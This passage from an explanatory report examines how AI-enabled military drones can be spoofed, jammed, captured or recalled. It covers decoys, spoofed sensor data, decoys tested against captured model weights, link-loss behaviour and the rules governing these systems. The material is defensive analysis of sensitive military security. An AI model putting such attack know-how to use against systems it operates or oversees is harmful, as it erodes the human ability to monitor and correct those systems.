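A result like that of HACMS applies only to the configuration that engineers tested, so somebody has to notice if a later update opens a new channel between the camera and the flight controls. But when GAO surveyed ten officials who were each building an AI-enabled weapon or tool, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring.

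### Acting on a world the enemy can alter

Strict Biba would forbid the High flight software to read the Low camera data, so the drone could not follow a boat or avoid another aircraft. The same problem arises with civilian GPS and with any radar whose echoes an enemy can imitate. Running the flight software at Low would not help, because it could not then change the High flight controls. Some program has to endorse the sensor data, and designers have three partial ways to make this safer.

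One way to detect decoys is to compare readings from different kinds of sensor. Suppose a decoy boat fools the camera 30% of the time and a heat sensor 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, it fools both only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. But an enemy who knows about the heat sensor will put a stove in the decoy, so the errors will no longer be independent. In the worst case, every decoy that fools the heat sensor also fools the camera, and decoys fool both 20% of the time.

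Biba's rules cannot express corroboration. Data from Low sensors stays Low however many of them agree, even when their agreement makes the data more reliable. A trusted program would have to decide how much agreement is enough to raise the data's integrity level, and its designers would have to justify that decision with tests in which someone seriously tries to deceive the program.

The designer can also restrict what a sighting may trigger. The analyst's drone might be free to turn towards a boat, photograph it and follow it for ten minutes, but not to leave its zone or alter another drone's task. A decoy could then waste ten minutes but could not draw the drone over a border. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes an older naval version of this approach. Before each deployment of the Aegis combat system, a ship's officers and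 senior enlisted crew prepare packages of permitted automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. These limits depend on the integrity of other data. If a drone relies on GPS to stay inside its zone and the signal is spoofed, it may cross the border while its software calculates that it is still inside.

The third partial answer is human approval. As with drone tasks, approval is weak if the officer sees only what the machine provides. People also defer to machines, and Feldman and colleagues mention that trust in the system contributed to friendly-fire losses involving Patriot missiles in Iraq. Speed is another problem, as in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' scenario where a weapon selects a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time.

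US doctrine may come to rely less on prior approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This may accurately describe current practice, since the passage in the guidance concerns future systems. Prior approval matters for integrity because a person who approves an action beforehand can endorse the data behind it, while a person who is monitoring the action can only try to interrupt it.

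None of these measures establishes that what the camera sees is real. Suppose the enemy moors a wooden decoy of a patrol boat in an inlet and a drone photographs it. The image can still pass every check. The camera signs it with a stored key, which proves that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. The time, place and security label are correct, and the encrypted link delivers the image intact to an analyst with the right clearance.

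Such decoys work in practice. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted them. To recognise the replicas, the Russians needed another source of information, such as a report of whether the launchers had ever fired, rather than more cryptography.

### Jamming and the loss of recall

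Authentication stops an enemy from giving the drone orders, but he can still stop it from hearing them. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer and the control station transmit with equal power and similar antennas, then at the drone the jammer's signal is stronger by a factor of

(dₛ / dⱼ)²,

where dₛ is the distance to the station and dⱼ is the distance to the jammer. With the station 50 kilometres away and the jammer one kilometre away, the factor is 2,500. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce the jammer's advantage, but a drone near the enemy and far from home starts in a bad position.

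The designer must therefore decide in advance what the drone does when its link fails, and every choice gives the enemy something.

| Behaviour without a link | Reason to choose it | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | The link may return | The drone uses up fuel in a predictable place |
| Return to base | The command keeps the drone | The mission ends, and spoofed GPS may lead the drone elsewhere |
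| Land at once | The drone can't stray | He may capture it |
| Continue the task | Jamming doesn't stop the mission | Headquarters can't correct or recall the drone |

A related conflict arises when the drone receives a message it can't verify, perhaps because the control station has been destroyed and a backup station has the wrong counter. If it refuses the message, its own side can't use the drone. If it has an emergency mode that accepts unverified commands, the enemy will look for that mode first. Even if the mode only accepts "return to base", anyone with a transmitter can cancel the mission. That risk might be acceptable for an armed drone, since missing a genuine recall could kill people, but it probably isn't for a reconnaissance drone.

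A better approach is to make the genuine recall easier to receive by sending it more slowly, which puts more energy into each bit. At one bit per second, a 64-bit code takes about a minute to send, and each bit carries a million times as much energy as a bit of video sent by the same transmitter at a million bits per second. The code could therefore get through jamming that blocks video. If the code is secret, random and valid only once, the enemy has almost no chance of guessing it. The drone must still keep a working receiver switched on.

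Alternatively, the drone's authority can expire. Each verified message lets it continue its task for a fixed time, L, after which it stops and returns home. If headquarters decides to recall it during jamming, the drone will carry on for at most L. An enemy who starts jamming just after a renewal must also continue for L to end the mission. A shorter L therefore limits how long the drone can operate against headquarters' wishes, but makes the mission easier to stop by jamming. L might be a few minutes for a drone that carries weapons and several hours for one that only takes photographs.

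Autonomy is attractive largely because it lets a vehicle keep working without a communications link. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, which reportedly has some autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. A weapon that can finish its attack without a link can still strike when its communications are jammed. But if the operator then sees a school bus beside the target, the jamming also blocks the order to stop.

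Russia and Ukraine have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the operator can still see and steer. But the cable limits the drone's range, can snag or break, and is no use to a vessel patrolling a long coast.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or company can disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's approval. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements conflict when heavy jamming cuts the link to a drone. Continuing the task better satisfies the first requirement, but nobody can monitor or correct the drone until the link returns.

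### When the enemy captures the vehicle

A drone carries its secrets within the enemy's reach, without the guards that protect an office computer. Whatever brought down the American RQ-170 drone, Iran could then take it apart at leisure. An Iranian engineer said that his colleagues had already learned from several less sophisticated American drones that Iran had shot down or captured earlier.

A drone with AI on board also carries its model's weights, so an enemy who captures the drone can test decoys against them, as with any stolen model. If the command trained the model on Top Secret satellite assessments, the weights are Top Secret too, and the enemy gets them with every drone it captures. A model meant to fly over hostile territory should therefore be trained on the least sensitive data that is good enough for its task.

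The drone can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a chip that erases it if someone opens the casing. Erasing a 256-bit key is much quicker than overwriting 100 megabytes of weights. The protection is weakest while the drone is running, because the model needs decrypted weights in memory. The trigger is also hard to set. If a rough landing erases the key, the drone's own crew may be unable to use the drone until they reload it. If only opening the casing erases the key, the enemy may look for a way in that doesn't disturb the sensor.

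Feldman and colleagues recommend giving systems different models, so that an enemy who captures one can't rely on it to predict the rest. They also warn that an enemy may be able to find weaknesses without capturing a system. If the command adapted a public model, retraining may have changed only a small part of it, so weaknesses the enemy finds in the public version may remain in the adapted one.

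If all the drones share one key, an enemy who captures one drone can command the whole fleet or send headquarters false video with valid tags. Giving each pair of drones its own key would limit this, but 100 drones would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 keys. With digital signatures, each drone needs only one private key, and the others hold the public key that verifies its messages. Headquarters can then tell the fleet to stop accepting a captured drone's signature, although this warning may not reach the other drones if the enemy is jamming them.

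### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or unauthorised interference. Systems that use AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and officials must monitor whether changes to a system or its environment require more testing.

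The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, even autonomous ones, so it does not cover the analyst's drone. It would apply if the command fitted the drone with a missile. But a spoofed reconnaissance drone can cross a border, fall into enemy hands or supply a false sighting that an armed drone acts on.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the current one refers to interference with the system's operation. The newer wording fits the technical problem better. The attack the Iranian engineer described interfered with the RQ-170's operation without taking over its command link, and a jammer interferes with a drone's operation without controlling it.

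The directive also deals with part of the recall problem. A weapon must complete an attack within limits on time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must end the attack. The rule does not help an operator who changes his mind while the weapon is still within its limits.

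NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 2026, but no update appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems and whether the department had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause incidents deliberately, according to his office. An enemy who tricked an American drone into attacking an ally's base might benefit more from the resulting dispute between the United States and its ally than from the damage to the base.

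NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for security testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The guiding principles that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019 are more relevant. Under them, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Neither document specifies how long a drone may act without a link or what it must erase if captured.

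Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that certain weapons are technically able to operate fully autonomously but remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If a software setting separates the two modes, it should be assigned High integrity, and changing it should require two people and a signed message.
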